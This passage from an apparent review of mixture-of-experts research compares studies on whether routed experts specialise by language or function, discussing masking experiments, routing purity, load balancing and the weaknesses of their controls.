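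They then masked one language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers, so the router had to select others. They tested the model on MGSM, a multilingual benchmark of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and a score for how consistently the model answered in the intended language.

| Language | Correct, default | Correct, early masked | Correct, late masked | Language score, default | Language score, late masked |
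|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

The effect was most striking for French, where the model solved as many problems as before when other experts replaced the late ones, but almost never kept its answers in French. Masking one language's late experts changed the average language score of the other languages by at most 0.2 points.

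The early experts were less exclusive than their name suggests. Masking those for Bengali also lowered Swahili accuracy from 54.8 to 34.4 per cent.

The comparison with other languages is also weaker than it looks. Experts exclusive to German seldom run on French, so masking them would hardly affect French whatever they compute. A stricter control would mask experts that run on French as often as the French-exclusive ones do, but also run on other languages.

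Masking exclusive experts in the middle layers had little effect in most languages, but those layers had few such experts. Chen, Cai and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which languages have the most exclusive experts, naming English and Chinese in one place and Bengali and Swahili in another. Differences in the number of masked experts could therefore explain some of the differences in damage.

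In a separate test, the researchers raised the scores of experts associated with English in the middle layers, which can bring in experts that the router would not have chosen. With the best size of increase they tried, average accuracy across six other languages on PolyMath, another multilingual mathematics benchmark, rose from 80.8 to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy in Swahili rose from 52.8 to 60.0 per cent, but accuracy in Japanese and German did not change.

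### Experts with one input and one output direction

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied much smaller experts. Their models have only 76 to 84 million parameters in total, with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert computes

E(x) = u · SiLU(w · x)

where w and u are vectors of 1,024 numbers and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. An expert therefore has 2,048 parameters, compared with about 176 million in a Mixtral expert. Its output always lies along the line of u, and the hidden state determines only how far along that line it goes.

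Multiplying u by the model's output matrix shows which tokens the expert makes more likely. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes names of European capitals. Ternovtsii and Bilak judged that about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts had a single clear category, while 65 per cent were moderately mixed. Most of the rest collected very common tokens or converted one kind of word into another.

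They then tested whether these labels predicted the experts' effects. Across 44 prompts, shifting the router towards a time expert more than quadrupled the probability of time words in the median case. Blocking one time expert lowered that probability by 33.7 per cent on relevant prompts, and blocking one geography expert lowered the probability of place words by 23.2 per cent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because those experts seldom ran on the test prompts.

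Blocking a random expert also had no effect, but this is a weak control. The models run about 12 of the 1,024 experts in each layer, so a random expert would usually have been idle anyway. Replacing an expert's output vector u provides better evidence. When Ternovtsii and Bilak did this to a geography expert, the probability of place words fell by 45.8 per cent on relevant prompts and did not change on unrelated ones.

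These experiments show functional specialisation directly, but the design of the experts makes it likely, because an expert that can only produce output along one direction has little capacity for several functions. A Mixtral expert contains 14,336 internal units roughly similar to these experts, each with its own output direction, so it could combine many functions even if every unit had a clear role.

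### How much the top expert contributes

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a single expert approximates a full layer in DeepSeekMoE, which runs six routed experts. They added the top-ranked expert's output to the residual stream and compared the result with the hidden state after adding all six. The cosine similarity reached 0.95 in some layers. Running one routed expert instead of six raised perplexity by only 5 per cent.

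The cosine similarity overstates the agreement, because both hidden states contain the same residual stream. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 1), the top expert's update is (0.5, 0) and the six-expert update is (0, 0.5). The updates are at right angles, but the resulting hidden states, (3.5, 1) and (3, 1.5), have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

Perplexity is a better measure, though the 5 per cent figure is ambiguous because Chaudhari and colleagues plotted the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. If the loss rose by 5 per cent from 2.5 nats, perplexity would rise by 13 per cent. A small average change can also hide a large drop in accuracy, like the one Shi and colleagues measured on GSM8K when DeepSeekMoE ran one routed expert.

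The experiment measures the effect on predictions, but it leaves the top expert in place. It suggests that the other five experts add little on many tokens, but it does not show whether an unchosen expert could have replaced the top expert.

### Training with a known division of data

For most training data, nobody knows how an ideal router would divide the tokens. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a case where they could specify a good division in advance. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, including Korean, Hebrew, Thai and German. The models have one layer with 32 experts of about eight million parameters each and use four experts per token, so each language can have its own four.

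Their reference router assigns only some tokens by language, because digits, punctuation and many names occur in every language. A classifier predicts each token's language without using its context. Half of the tokens, those with the most confident correct predictions, go to their language's four experts, and a learned router handles the rest. This arrangement gave a lower loss than any fully learned router they tested. Sending every token to its language's experts gave the highest loss in the comparison. Specialisation by language therefore helped only for tokens that clearly belonged to one language.

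They scored learned routers by *routing purity*, which is the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over all experts. If one expert receives 90 per cent of these tokens from Thai and another receives 50 per cent from Hebrew, their average purity is 0.7. An expert that receives all eight languages equally has a purity of 0.125.

Purity depended heavily on how many sequences training used to balance the experts' workloads, and much less on the balancing method. Each training sequence contained one language, so balancing within a single sequence pushed tokens of that language towards all 32 experts. Balancing over up to 64 sequences let an expert handle mainly one language and still receive its share of the work.

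A derivation by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick helps to explain this. They write each hidden state in a batch as μ + ξ, where μ is shared by all the tokens and ξ differs between them. If μ raised some experts' scores more than others', those experts would run too often, so balancing trains the router to ignore μ. When a batch contains only one language, μ probably includes most of the information that identifies the language.

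Across 98 settings, models with purer and better-balanced routing tended to have a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary data. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 lowered the loss, especially on specialised text such as scientific papers, although the workloads were equally even in both cases. They attribute this to better specialisation, but they could not measure purity in these models because the right division of ordinary data is unknown.

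The testbed uses purity to measure routing, and its loss comparisons show which divisions are useful for training. It does not show whether one trained expert could replace another.

### Which disagreements remain

These works differ in what they measure and in expert size. In the table, sizes marked "under" are upper limits, calculated by dividing a model's total parameters by its number of routed experts.

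| Source | Main models | Parameters per expert | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | 176 million | Routing |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B | under 10 million | Routing; effect of masking in one model |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | GPT-OSS-20B and others | under 28 million in GPT-OSS-20B | Routing; effect of removal in one model |
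| Lasy and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, OLMoE | under 28 million | Routing |
| Chen, Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | under 5 million | Routing; effect of masking and steering |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | Their own small models | 2,048 | Routing; effect of blocking, steering and rewriting |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | DeepSeekMoE | under 10 million | Routing; effect of omitting lower-ranked experts |
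| Falke and colleagues | Their own small models | about 8 million | Routing; loss after training |

Much of the dispute comes from different definitions of specialisation. Researchers who expect one broad subject per expert find little specialisation, while those who look for syntax, languages or narrow features find a good deal. Both findings could be true of the same expert. The judgement also depends on the baseline, since eleven clusters of features look scattered compared with the single cluster that one subject would produce, but fairly orderly compared with the 16.6 expected by chance.

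Model design accounts for other differences. Mixtral's few large experts each have to cover more kinds of text than OLMoE's many small ones. Balancing expert use over a narrow range of text can also suppress specialisation.

The evidence on early layers is harder to reconcile. Chen, Cai and colleagues found many language-exclusive experts in the first layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Falke and colleagues trained a deeper version of their model, with four expert layers, and found that language purity was low in the first and highest in the last. Language purity is an average over all experts, so it can be low even when a few are highly specialised, but this difference in measures may not explain the whole contrast.

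It is also unclear how far functional specialisation extends beyond language in models of ordinary size. Athmaram and colleagues found experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that made religious words more likely when they ran with a large enough weight. This finding shows what those experts promote, but not whether other experts could do the same.

Researchers could separate what an expert does from how often it runs by testing it only on tokens the router already sends to it. For an expert linked to French, they could replace it with an unchosen expert at the same gate weight and compare the rise in loss on French tokens with the rise on other tokens. A larger rise on French tokens would be evidence that the expert's function is specialised, and not just that the router sends it a lot of French.
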